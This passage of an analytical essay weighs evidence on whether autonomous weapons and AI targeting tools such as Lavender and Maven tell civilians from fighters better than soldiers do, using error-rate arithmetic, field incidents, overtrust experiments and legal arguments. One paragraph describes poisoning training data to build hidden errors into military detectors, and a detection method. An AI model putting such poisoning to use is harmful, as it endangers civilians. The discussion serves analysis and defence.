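The SGR-A1 may well recognise raised hands. It is stationary and monitors a strip of land with no civilians in it, and a person facing the camera with both arms up is among the easiest cases. But in Wood's sources, the claim that it does this reliably is unjustified, because it rests on one sentence with no published measurement behind it. Samsung has denied that the gun can fire by itself, though Velez-Green cites several reports that it can. If Samsung is right, the operator has to notice the raised hands.

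### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

In the earlier example of a town with 100 hidden fighters, an observer who was right 95 per cent of the time marked mostly civilians. The same would happen in a village of 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters. A system with the same accuracy would flag 19 of the fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so only 28 per cent of the people flagged would be fighters.

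Suppose the operators raise the threshold, so that the system identifies 70 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the civilians.

| Rule for flagging someone | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 14 | about 5 | 74% |
| Original threshold, passed in two independent looks | 18 | about 2 | 88% |

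The higher threshold gives some support to Arkin's idea that a machine should wait for certainty. It spares 44 civilians but lets five more fighters go, which is the kind of trade-off the rule of doubt requires. But about a quarter of the people flagged are still civilians, and the system misses six of the 20 fighters. If soldiers would have caught more of the fighters, the weapon fails Arkin's condition that it must not do its military job worse than they would.

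The same arithmetic shows how demanding real certainty would be:

odds that a flagged person is a fighter = (fighters ÷ civilians) × (share of fighters flagged ÷ share of civilians flagged).

In the village, the odds that a person picked at random is a fighter are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. At the higher threshold, the system flags 70 per cent of fighters and 0.5 per cent of civilians, so the odds that a flagged person is a fighter are 140 times higher (0.70 ÷ 0.005), or 140 to 49. If the army wanted 99 per cent of flagged people to be fighters, while still catching 70 per cent of the fighters, the system could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 6,900. None of the recent military tests measured an error rate that low.

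A robot that waits can also move closer and look again, which may help more than a stricter threshold. The last row of the table shows that two looks of ordinary accuracy catch more fighters and flag fewer civilians than the strict threshold does, if the errors in the two looks are independent.

Independent evidence is hard to get. If software mistakes a mop for a rifle in one image, it will probably make the same mistake in most of a hundred images taken from the same angle within a second. Images taken from the other side of the yard, or with a different sensor, are more nearly independent. Waiting therefore helps if the robot uses the time to gather a different kind of evidence, but it helps very little if the robot keeps watching from the same place with the same sensor. Even a new camera angle might not help it tell whether a person on a roof with a telephone is a lookout.

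The base rate also affects the certainty threshold in Arkin's ethical governor. If a score of 95 per cent is accurate in a test where half the people are fighters, the same score in the village means a probability of only 28 per cent that the person is a fighter. Engineers could correct the score with the formula if they knew the base rate, but nobody can count the hidden fighters in a village.

### Unfamiliar weather, places and enemies

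A measured error rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) took 289 images of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and used a general-purpose classifier to sort them into types such as trucks and self-propelled artillery. The classifier was right 81 per cent of the time in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third, a spread that the researchers link to the quality of the footage. An army that had tested the classifier only on the first two videos would have expected it to be wrong less than a fifth of the time, but it was wrong more than half the time on the third.

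Software can make fine distinctions when it has enough clear examples. Another classifier in the same study, trained on more than 6,000 photographs from the web, told 93 breeds of dog apart with 90 per cent accuracy. Pictures from war are fewer and worse. Bad weather, smoke, camouflage and partial cover are common, and Alblas and colleagues point out that testers cannot try every possible combination.

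Camouflage can prevent software from classifying an object that it can still detect. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a set of test images of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting or camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor. The vehicles mostly remain easy to see, but the camouflage hides the details that distinguish one type from another. A person wrapped in a blanket poses much the same problem, because the software may find the person easily but have no good evidence of what is under the blanket.

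Training a system for new conditions can also make it worse in old ones. When Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs, the detectors performed better on aerial images but worse on ground-level images.

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that accuracy declines as the fighting moves away from the conditions in the training data, for instance when an army changes its uniforms. They also describe a common way of testing, in which engineers randomly split one dataset into training and testing parts. This can be badly misleading with video. If frames from the same afternoon end up in both parts, the system may score well because it has learned what that afternoon looked like. A fairer test would use places, seasons and enemy units that are absent from the training data.

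Alblas and colleagues are trying to find a system's weak spots automatically. Their method groups test images by surroundings, and a vision-language model then describes what the images in each group have in common. Engineers might learn, for example, that most errors happen in snow. In dog photographs, the method picked out disturbances the researchers had deliberately added. In military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not think the method can yet replace human inspection.

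Soldiers also do worse in smoke and in unfamiliar places. But a soldier in smoke usually knows that he can't see properly, whereas a classifier may still give its output a high confidence score.

### Deception and tampering

An enemy will try to make a recognition system fail. Fighters can feign surrender, use decoys or paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. These tricks can fool people too, but a classifier can sometimes also mislabel an image because of small changes that a person would barely notice.

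An enemy who can tamper with the training data may be able to build in an error that ordinary tests do not reveal, without being on the battlefield. *AutoDetect* (2025) proposes a method for detecting this kind of attack on military object detectors. Large, representative collections of military images are rarely public, so the researchers had to create their own collection of military and civilian vehicle images to test the method. They acknowledge that it is limited in size and variety and that the vehicles in it appear unrealistically large. Scarce data also make the attack harder to rule out, since developers with little footage of their own are more likely to use images they cannot check.

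Neither Liezenga and colleagues nor Shuvo and colleagues gave an opponent the chance to study the detectors and adapt to them. The detectors would therefore probably have higher error rates against a determined enemy than they did in these tests.

### The same mistake in every copy

A system with a low average error rate can still be far more dangerous to one group of people than to others. At the higher threshold, the software wrongly flags about five of the 980 civilians in the village. If its errors are random, each civilian has a risk of about one in 200. But suppose the software mistakes shepherds' crooks for rifles, and all five are among the village's 15 shepherds. The overall error rate is still about 0.5 per cent, but a shepherd's risk is one in three and other civilians are not wrongly flagged at all.

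Copying the software spreads this kind of error. If 100 patrols each meet a shepherd, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of shooting him by mistake, about five shepherds will die, and more than 15 deaths are very unlikely. If the patrols are replaced with 100 identical weapons, and there is a 5 per cent chance that their software has the flaw with crooks, most likely no shepherd dies, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 do. The average number of deaths is the same in both cases, so an army that compared only averages would miss the risk of all 100 dying.

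Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either, because soldiers share training, orders and rumours. Engineers can correct a flaw in every copy of a program at once, but only after someone has found it. Colijn and Podar stress that people have little insight into how such systems reach their results, so engineers may discover a flaw only after someone investigates the first deaths.

### How to compare soldiers and machines

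No published study seems to have given soldiers and a machine the same identification task.

A simple comparison would show soldiers and machines the same recordings and ask for a decision on each person. Written scenarios like those researchers give to language models would not test recognition, because they already state what the person is holding. Recordings isolate recognition but leave much of Arkin's argument untested, since the soldier cannot shout a warning and the robot cannot move closer. Testing that would require a field exercise with actors and weapons that record a shot without firing one. The organisers would know each actor's role in advance: farmers with rifles, medics in uniform, fighters in civilian clothes, wounded people, and people surrendering clearly or clumsily.

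In an exercise comparing soldiers with a machine, most of the actors would have to play civilians, so that neither the soldiers nor the machine learned to expect a fighter. The exercise should take place somewhere that does not appear in the machine's training data, and the machine should use only the sensors and computer it would carry in war. The soldiers should have normal rules of engagement and a commander to consult, and some of them should be short of sleep. A separate team should have time to study the soldiers and the machine and try to fool them. Even then, the soldiers would probably be calmer than in combat, which would bias the result in their favour.

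To account for both kinds of error, the organisers could set the machine's threshold so that it misses the same share of fighters as the soldiers do, then compare how many protected people each shoots.

The number of people needed for these tests is a serious obstacle. If a system wrongly flags none of *n* civilians, and the cases are independent, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.5 per cent therefore takes about 600 civilians without a mistake, and showing that it is below one in 6,900 takes more than 20,000. Separate claims about people who are wounded or surrendering would need similar numbers for each group. Repeated frames of the same person do not count as new cases. This is a reason for caution about the 289 images from Ukraine, which come from only three videos.

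Such an exercise should also test soldiers who see the machine's labels but decide for themselves. If they shot the fewest protected people, the result would favour a decision-support system over an autonomous weapon, even if the machine alone had done better than the unaided soldiers.

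## What weapons and targeting software already in use show

No army has published an exercise of that kind, but several have used autonomous weapons and targeting software in war. They have used weapons aimed at missiles and radars for decades. Weapons that pick out people or strike where people are have a much shorter and more disputed record.

### Weapons aimed at objects

More than twenty states besides the United States have adopted the Phalanx naval gun. According to Sari, similar weapons include the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the German MANTIS system, which shoots down rockets and artillery shells.

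Distinction is easy for weapons that intercept missiles and shells because almost nothing civilian moves like one, so even a crude target profile produces few false positives. The Harpy, which dives onto radars, has a slightly harder task because airports and merchant ships also use radar, but its database of signals should exclude most of those. Aircraft are harder still to distinguish because airliners and warplanes fly in the same airspace. The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter jet, and a weapon that judged aircraft only by speed and direction could make the same mistake.

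There seems to be no public count of how often these weapons have fired at the wrong object. Even if such errors are rare, the officers who switch on a Phalanx far out at sea deserve much of the credit, because they have already done most of the distinguishing by choosing a place with few civilians.

Developers are now extending this kind of weapon to vehicles on land. *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a small drone at a snow-covered Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. The claim comes from Scaleout, which made the software. A press release about the event from BAE Systems Bofors, whose parent company made the drone, did not mention the hit. Even if the account is accurate, the drone chose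 among objects that people had placed on a test range, with no civilian traffic present.

### Drones that finish an attack without a pilot

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Developers responded with software that takes over for what soldiers call the "last mile". The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and the software tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported in June that drones with this software could reach a target after losing the link, but could not distinguish targets independently. By January 2026 both armies had drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026).

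These drones provide little evidence about whether a machine can tell civilians from combatants, because the pilot has already made that judgement. The software only has to keep tracking the object the pilot chose. It may drift onto something similar nearby, such as the next van in a queue. It may also stay on the chosen target after the situation has changed. If a soldier jumps out of the targeted truck and raises both hands, a pilot with a working link can turn the drone away, as article 57 requires, but nobody can do so once the link is gone. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, so whether the software makes such deaths more or less likely depends on which weapon the army would otherwise have used.

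Software can also influence the pilot's choice. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов»* quotes an enthusiastic user who says the software detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it when the user may not be able to see it. A pilot who attacks whatever is inside the square has formally chosen the target but relied on the software to recognise it.

### Whether a weapon has selected a person by itself

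Landmines have for generations killed whoever sets them off, civilian or combatant. There still seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which a weapon that searches for and classifies targets has selected and killed a particular person, though three incidents come close.

The earliest example is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts described Turkish-made drones there that were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) pointed out that the panel's report did not make clear whether these drones had killed anyone.

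The second was a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, which became public in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without human input. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, and the government has not confirmed it. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) adds that the drones were to attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the company inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them.

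If the account is true, machines selected and killed people, but it does not show that they distinguished fighters from civilians. A drone that attacks anyone in an area will hit no civilians as long as only enemy soldiers are there. Whoever set the area's boundaries had to judge whether that was the case. A wounded or surrendering soldier inside them would have had no protection unless the software could recognise that he was wounded or surrendering, and the reports do not mention that it could.

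The third incident has the best evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators had programmed it to fly to the station and then select its exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise. Kramer reported this for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, citing Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before it reached the tanks.

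Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why the investigators believe that no pilot was involved. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and they carried small Nvidia computers, a model that costs a few hundred dollars. Because the data were unencrypted, experts could view the stored pictures of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of target. However, the newspaper's photographs show two other drones from the attacks, not the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed what the computers were, but all the information about how the software behaved comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising such attacks.

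Since the 1980s, Tomahawk cruise missiles have navigated by matching a camera's view to stored pictures, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* explains. The software used in Zaporizhzhia also selects the object to hit, which is new.

As far as the evidence shows, the drone's software looked for tanks and did not classify people, so it did not mistake the three victims for soldiers. The drone killed them when a navigation failure caused it to hit a building. The failure to distinguish civilian from military objects happened earlier, when people chose the target. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the station was a civilian object, the attack was unlawful, regardless of how accurately the drone could recognise a tank.

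Kramer also reports that some experts argue armies should eventually have to put such software in their weapons, because an unguided bomb or shell falls without any check on what is below. This argument resembles Wood's comparison between the small drone and the bomb. It would apply to Zaporizhzhia only if the software could have recognised people at the station and called off the attack, and nobody has reported finding that function in the code.

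Both armies are still developing these weapons. According to Meduza, Ukraine's former defence minister said that its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. Ukraine does not officially field such systems. Small Wars Journal also states that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with widespread reports of last-mile software.

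### Lavender

Decision-support systems have a longer record with human targets, and an error rate has been reported for at least one. Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The magazine +972 described it in April 2024, relying on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to the investigation, quoted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the target was male.

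The officers reportedly knew that Lavender made "errors" in about 10 per cent of cases. Citing The Guardian, Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the system had identified 37,000 potential targets. If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

That 10 per cent is presumably the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, not the chance that a given civilian would be marked. The 3,700 people wrongly marked would be about one in 600 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants. By that measure, Lavender would have a lower false positive rate than the stricter system in the village example, which wrongly flagged one civilian in 200. But because it searched such a large population, it would still have put thousands of civilians on a list of people to kill. The reports also don't say how many militants it missed, or whether the "errors" include the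 people it occasionally marked who had only a loose connection to a militant group.

The reported check could catch very few of these mistakes. Confirming that the target is male removes women whom the system has marked, but not men wrongly marked because of their name or telephone. Checking each of 37,000 people for 20 seconds would take one officer about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. Checking each for an hour would take roughly 18 years. An army that wants to use such a list quickly therefore has a strong reason to keep the checks short.

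The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. It said that Lavender's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Both accounts may be literally true, because an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds has made a decision but has barely checked Lavender's output. These figures describe the war's early stages, and no later error rate for Lavender seems to be public.

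### Maven

The first version of the US military's Maven system picked out objects in video from surveillance drones. A week after combat trials began, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps later developed it into the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2026 *The Brain of the Battlefield*, published by the US military's DVIDS, described it as a "digital spotter" that searches thousands of hours of video for things like enemy vehicles.

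In test results made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time. Maven was trained largely on data from deserts and did worse elsewhere. The tests are one of the few published comparisons of people and a military recognition system, but the analysts were looking at images rather than fighting, and neither they nor Maven had to decide who was a civilian. The figures are also too old to describe the software of 2026, and no newer comparison seems to be available. Maven's advantage at the time of the tests was speed, which makes it attractive to an army whether or not it is more accurate.

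### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. The school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

In March, a preliminary American military investigation found that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike and had used outdated targeting data, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Sources told The Washington Post that an intelligence error was the probable cause, in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence.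 The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Then in September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, listing overreliance on AI as one contributing cause alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline attributes more to AI than the article does. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but the Pentagon has published nothing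 that settles what part AI played.

If these reports are accurate, the software and the people share the blame. The software recommended striking a school, and people approved the strike despite warnings from software that the information was old. Human analysts working from the same old images might have made the same mistake, as people did with the hospital in Afghanistan. But Erfan writes that the military used AI for work that had once taken analysts hours, and during those hours somebody might have looked for a newer picture.

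### How people respond to a machine's advice

Human approval of each attack, which armies often cite in response to worries about such software, protects civilians only if the person approving can recognise bad advice and is willing to reject it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One of the places then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were random and agreed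 with theirs half the time.

The first experiment had 135 participants. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and they reversed the corresponding decision about whether to fire in 61.9 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, little better than guessing. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, most participants also deferred to the robot, slightly more often to the most humanlike one than to the least.

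Participants also used some judgement about when to give way. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed, then in every 100 disagreements they abandoned about 38 correct answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones, reversing 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their mistakes. They gave way more readily when they felt unsure, which is sensible if the adviser knows something. Participants who first judged the people they saw to be civilians were also less likely to change their minds than those who first judged them to be enemies, so the robot's disagreement was somewhat less likely to move people towards killing than away from it.

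Holbrook and colleagues make clear that their experiment did not model real targeting. The participants had to rely on a fleeting memory and could not zoom in, consult a colleague or ask for a second drone. Trained officers might resist more. On the other hand, the participants had no commander waiting for an answer. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot who receives a rapid list of targets in combat might overlook one wrong entry, such as a civilian aircraft. The paper also notes that some weapons already operate so fast that their controllers feel overwhelmed.

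People trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones when they can find out whose answer was right. In many of the studies that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews, participants learned the true answer after each decision. Holbrook and colleagues withheld it, which is closer to war, where an officer may never learn who was in a bombed house. Without that feedback, trust may depend on things that have little to do with accuracy. Participants in the drone simulation deferred to the robot more often if they thought it was intelligent. In the experiment described in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people distrusted a software agent most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, that people may more readily take a report at face value when the agent states that it has "marked" the target.

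### A person working with a machine

Armies usually choose among ways of combining soldiers and machines, though the question of which distinguishes better assumes they will use one or the other. A pilot in Ukraine selects a truck, and software steers the drone into it. An analyst receives a list from Maven and passes some of it to a commander. According to Sari, even an autonomous weapon is used only after a long process in which people and other software narrow down the possible targets.

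A combination can be worse than the person alone. Suppose an analyst and a program each classify people as fighters or civilians, and their errors are independent. The analyst is right with probability *h* and the program with probability *m*. When they disagree, the analyst gives way in a share *g* of cases. The final answer is then right with probability

*hm* + (1 − *g*) × *h*(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*(1 − *h*).

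The first term covers cases where both are right, the second those where only the analyst is right and keeps their answer, and the third those where only the program is right and the analyst adopts its answer. The table assumes an analyst who is right 84 per cent of the time, like those in the Maven comparison, and who switches to the program's answer in 58.3 per cent of disagreements, like the participants in the drone simulation. The last two columns show a different procedure, in which the army acts only when the analyst and the program agree.

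| Accuracy of the program | Accuracy when the analyst often gives way | Accuracy of shared answers | Cases left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 89% | 43% |
| 84% | 84% | 96% | 27% |
| 95% | 90% | 99% | 19% |

An analyst who often defers to the weakest program does much worse than one who ignores it. Deferring to the strongest program improves the analyst's results, but they are still worse than the program's alone. So an analyst and a program together can make more errors than the better of the two would alone. The better procedure is to treat every disagreement between them as doubt, which the rule of doubt makes a reason not to attack. Even the weakest program helps under that procedure, though the army has to hold fire or look again in more than 40% of cases.

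These benefits depend on the analyst and the program making errors independently. At Minab, an analyst and a program that both relied on the same outdated information could have agreed and both been wrong. The benefits also depend on the analyst making a judgment before seeing the program's output. Participants in the drone simulation had to do that, whereas the officers who reportedly used Lavender started from its list.

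The useful comparison is therefore between entire decision-making processes, including how much time people have and what happens when they disagree with the software. An autonomous weapon might do better than a soldier who approves a faulty target list without checking it, but worse than two analysts who have an hour to decide and software that flags old photographs.

### Why the field record cannot settle the question

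Governments keep most of the evidence secret. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still demanding the Pentagon's findings on Minab in July 2026. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months after the attack. Autonomous weapons may make investigation harder. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon with no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because some drones failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the computers, and a more careful army would leave much less evidence.

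The known cases are also a biased sample. Journalists hear about a drone that kills a student at a petrol station, but not about one that flies over a market and correctly attacks no one. Calculating an error rate for either machines or soldiers requires counting the people they correctly left alone. In principle, a machine could keep that count better than any patrol by recording every person it classified and did not attack. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys any record it has not already transmitted, and many of these drones are designed to work without a radio link.

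There is also no matched group of soldiers for comparison. InternetUA notes that nobody knows how the drones near Chasiv Yar performed compared with human pilots. A fair comparison would need pilots to search the same kind of area, at the same time of day, for the same enemy. Even a tenfold difference in civilian deaths per attack would mean little if one group attacked trenches and the other attacked apartment buildings. Lavender's 10 per cent can't be compared with human performance either, because there is no figure for lists that Israeli analysts drew up without it.

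Commanders choose how much error to accept. The officers who approved Lavender's lists reportedly knew about the 10 per cent error rate and went ahead. If they had insisted on stronger evidence for each name, the same software would probably have produced a shorter list with fewer mistakes. Soldiers' records also depend on such choices, as looser rules of engagement in Afghanistan showed. A comparison between a machine under a permissive commander and soldiers under a strict one would mostly measure the difference between the commanders.

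## Whether fewer mistakes would be enough in law and morality

Even if a fair comparison showed that an army's machine shot fewer civilians by mistake than its soldiers did, using the machine could still be unlawful. The law of war has no test of average accuracy, and a court would examine whether the people who launched a particular attack had taken the required care. The moral dispute would also remain, since some critics object to a machine killing even a correctly identified enemy.

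### Lawful in one place, unlawful in another

Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the principle of distinction governs attacks and the people who carry them out, not weapons. Rifles are legal even though they can't tell a soldier from a child, because the person holding the rifle has to do that. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Some anti-tank weapons find vehicles by sound or ground vibrations, so they may strike a bulldozer or a combine harvester. A commander could lawfully use one in an empty desert but perhaps not beside a building site. Even there, Wood would allow it if destroying the enemy's tanks was critical, no more discriminating weapon was available, and the danger to the workers did not outweigh the military advantage.

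The argument has limits. Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and Wood accepts that a weapon with no limits on where or how long it operates could endanger people over a large area.

This is a good answer to the claim that poor recognition makes every autonomous weapon unlawful. But it requires commanders to know how a weapon will behave in a particular place, and they may often have to guess. The vehicle classifier tested on videos from Ukraine, for example, was nearly twice as accurate on one video as on another.

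### The bomb and the drone

Wood tests the argument with a difficult case. An enemy command centre stands beside an office block where a few dozen people work. Wood assumes that the command centre is valuable enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths, and that the attacker has two weapons.

| | Precision-guided bomb | Small armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers inside | Kills all of them | Kills all of them, recognising their combat dress |
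| Civilians inside, usually 5 to 10 | Kills all of them | Kills 3 to 5 |
| Office block next door | Small risk | No risk if the operator confines the drone to the command centre |
| Why civilians die | They are in the building | The drone mistakes mops and telephone receivers for guns |

The objection to the drone is that it makes civilians the object of attack, which no military advantage can justify. It picks out a cleaner and fires at her, and whoever launched it knew that it would probably do this to some civilian. By contrast, the attacker aims the bomb at a building, and the law treats the deaths of civilians inside as incidental harm, so on this view the only question is whether that harm is excessive.

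Wood replies that neither the commander nor the drone breaks the law. At launch, the commander directs the drone at a military objective, with the same intention as if dropping the bomb. If the drone's poor ability to distinguish made the launch unlawful, dropping the bomb would be worse, because it can't distinguish at all. The commander does nothing new when the drone later fires at the cleaner. The drone can't break the law either, because Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence and only an agent can act. In Wood's account, the drone merely executes a process, much as a shell follows its trajectory.

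Wood is right that the responsibility must lie with a person. The reply is less convincing about what that person is attacking. The drone fires at people one at a time and may leave the building standing, so it is odd to call the building its target. If soldiers stormed the command centre on foot and one of them shot a cleaner, he could not defend himself by saying he was attacking the command centre. He would have to explain why he took her for a fighter. He might have a good explanation, but a commander who launches the attack expecting three to five such errors has already accepted them.

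However, under this objection the commander could use the bomb, which would kill all ten civilians, but not the drone, which would kill at most five of them. A rule that exists to protect civilians should not have this result, even if Wood's description of the target is strained.

The example suggests a better solution than either weapon as described. The drone finds every soldier by reliably recognising combat dress. It kills the cleaners because it also looks for guns, which it recognises less well. If the operator set it to ignore guns and fire only at people in combat dress, it would still find every soldier and would spare nearly all the civilians. The duty to take feasible precautions would presumably require that setting. The dilemma would remain only if some of the officers wore civilian clothes.

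Surrender is a further difficulty because a drone moving from room to room, unlike a bomb, gives people time to surrender. Wood acknowledges in a note that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful, because the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Autonomous weapons therefore arguably need some minimal way to recognise people who are *hors de combat*, unless commanders use them only for single strikes. A drone that kills everyone in combat dress would need one.

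Wood also mentions a more radical view, attributed to some scholars and the International Criminal Court, that even the bomb violates distinction because the attacker knows that destroying the building will kill the civilians inside. Wood rejects this because an army could then protect any headquarters by filling it with hostages.

### Verifying each target

Wood concentrates on the decision to launch. Sari examines the duty to verify targets and concludes that part of the work has to come later. A weapon searching for mobile rocket launchers illustrates the four elements of the duty:

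1. Gathering information: the sensors detect a large vehicle on a road.
2. Assessing its reliability: someone or something judges whether the image is clear enough, and the other reports recent enough, to trust.
3. Legal characterisation: someone determines that rocket launchers are military objectives.
4. Individuating the target: someone or something confirms that this vehicle, the one about to be hit, is a launcher and not a lorry.

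The operators can decide before launch that launchers are lawful targets, but they can't yet confirm that a particular vehicle is a launcher, because the weapon hasn't found any vehicles. Sari therefore concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty when activating a weapon that selects its own targets. The duty continues until someone or something has identified the specific person or object to be attacked.

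How much of this work the machine does depends on its design. The Harpy recognises a target by its hostile radar signal and dives at once. That signal is also what puts the target in the category the operators chose. Sari contrasts the Harpy with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition, but with more freedom than the manufacturer describes for the munition's standard use. This weapon would search for several kinds of vehicle, rank those it found and track one until impact. It would recognise vehicles by learned features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so how well the operators' legal decision protected civilians would depend on how closely the learned features matched that decision.

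The ICRC holds that people must make every legal assessment, so before activating a weapon they must assess every strike it might carry out. Sari answers that people cannot assess an object that nobody has found yet. Applied consistently, the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion that a few scholars accept but the ICRC does not. Sari argues that article 57 binds those who plan or decide on an attack but does not explicitly require people to do all the verification themselves. A weapon that holds fire when its confidence falls below a suitable threshold is applying the rule of doubt.

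But Sari thinks the law requires commanders to involve people in verifying a target, other things being equal, if this is feasible and people would do it more reliably than the machine. He makes an exception where the delay would lose far more in military advantage than it gained in protection. That exception could become very wide, because an army that has organised its operations around speed will nearly always find a human check too slow.

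States also disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Sari reports that Norway's manual requires a person or object to be more likely than not a lawful target, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which rules out speculation. In the earlier village example, 28 per cent of the people flagged at the original threshold were fighters, which would fail even Norway's standard. At the higher threshold, 74 per cent were fighters, which would meet Norway's standard but perhaps not France's. Sari doubts that any fixed figure is right, because the certainty needed should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

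Sari's analysis also bears on the command centre. The rule against excessive harm applies only to an attack on a specific military objective, so the commander must first verify the target. If the target is the building, the commander can count the cleaners' deaths as incidental harm, as Wood does. If each person the drone fires at is a separate target, the commander must verify each one, and can't treat expected cases of mistaken identity like harm to bystanders from a bomb. Sari emphasises the specific person or object that the force will strike, which seems to favour the second reading.

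A mistake does not automatically break the law, because the duty is to do everything feasible to verify the target. A weapon's error rate is relevant evidence, but the available alternatives matter as much. A commander with no better way to verify the target could lawfully attack with a less accurate weapon, while an attack with a very accurate one could be unlawful if an operator could easily have checked the picture and prevented its one mistake.

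### Better than which soldier?

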